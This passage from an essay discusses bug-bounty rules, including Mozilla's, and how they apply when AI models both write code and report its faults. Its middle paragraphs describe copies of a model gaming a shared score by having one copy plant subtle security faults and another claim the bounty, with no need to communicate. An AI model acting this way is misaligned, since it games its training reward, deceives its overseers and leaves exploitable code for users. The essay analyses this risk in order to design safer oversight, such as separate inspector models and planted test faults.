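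Other rules make it harder to plant a fault and profit from it through someone else. If two outsiders report the same bug within 48 hours, they split the payment, so an accomplice who files a second report adds nothing to the total. Mozilla also gives its own automated tools seven days to find a bug before it pays for an outside report. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) explains that some researchers had been racing those tools to report the same bugs. As a side effect, the delay would probably deny payment to someone who planted an obvious fault, because the tools would find it first. A subtle fault would be more likely to earn the bounty, but also more dangerous if an attacker found it first.

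The rule is hard to apply when nobody can say who caused a fault. Two harmless changes by different programmers can combine to create a security hole. An AI system might suggest a flawed design that a person then turns into code, or approve someone else's mistake in review. A narrow definition of authorship would let the system collect a bounty for a fault it had encouraged, while a broad one would exclude many of the people and systems most familiar with the code.

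Training copies of an AI model on a combined score could also make it worthwhile for one copy to lose points so that another gains more, as in the Jane Street comparison. One copy would write the faulty code and another would claim the bounty. A rule that treats copies as separate authors would allow this. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, because the same model could learn both to write a certain kind of fault and to look for it.

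Treating all copies of a model as one author would stop one copy from planting faults for another to report, but a model that had written most of a project would then get no reward for finding faults in it. The overseer could instead deduct from the writing copy's score whatever it adds to the reporting copy's score for each fault. Their combined score would then no longer rise when they planted a fault and reported it, but it also wouldn't rise when they reported an accidental one.

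The overseer could avoid this trade-off by training the inspector separately and giving the writer no share of the inspector's rewards. Using a different model as the inspector would be safer still, since a copy of the writer might share its habits and miss the same faults. The overseer could reward the inspector equally for accurately reporting faults and for accurately reporting that the code was clean, and could plant faults to check whether the inspector was really looking.
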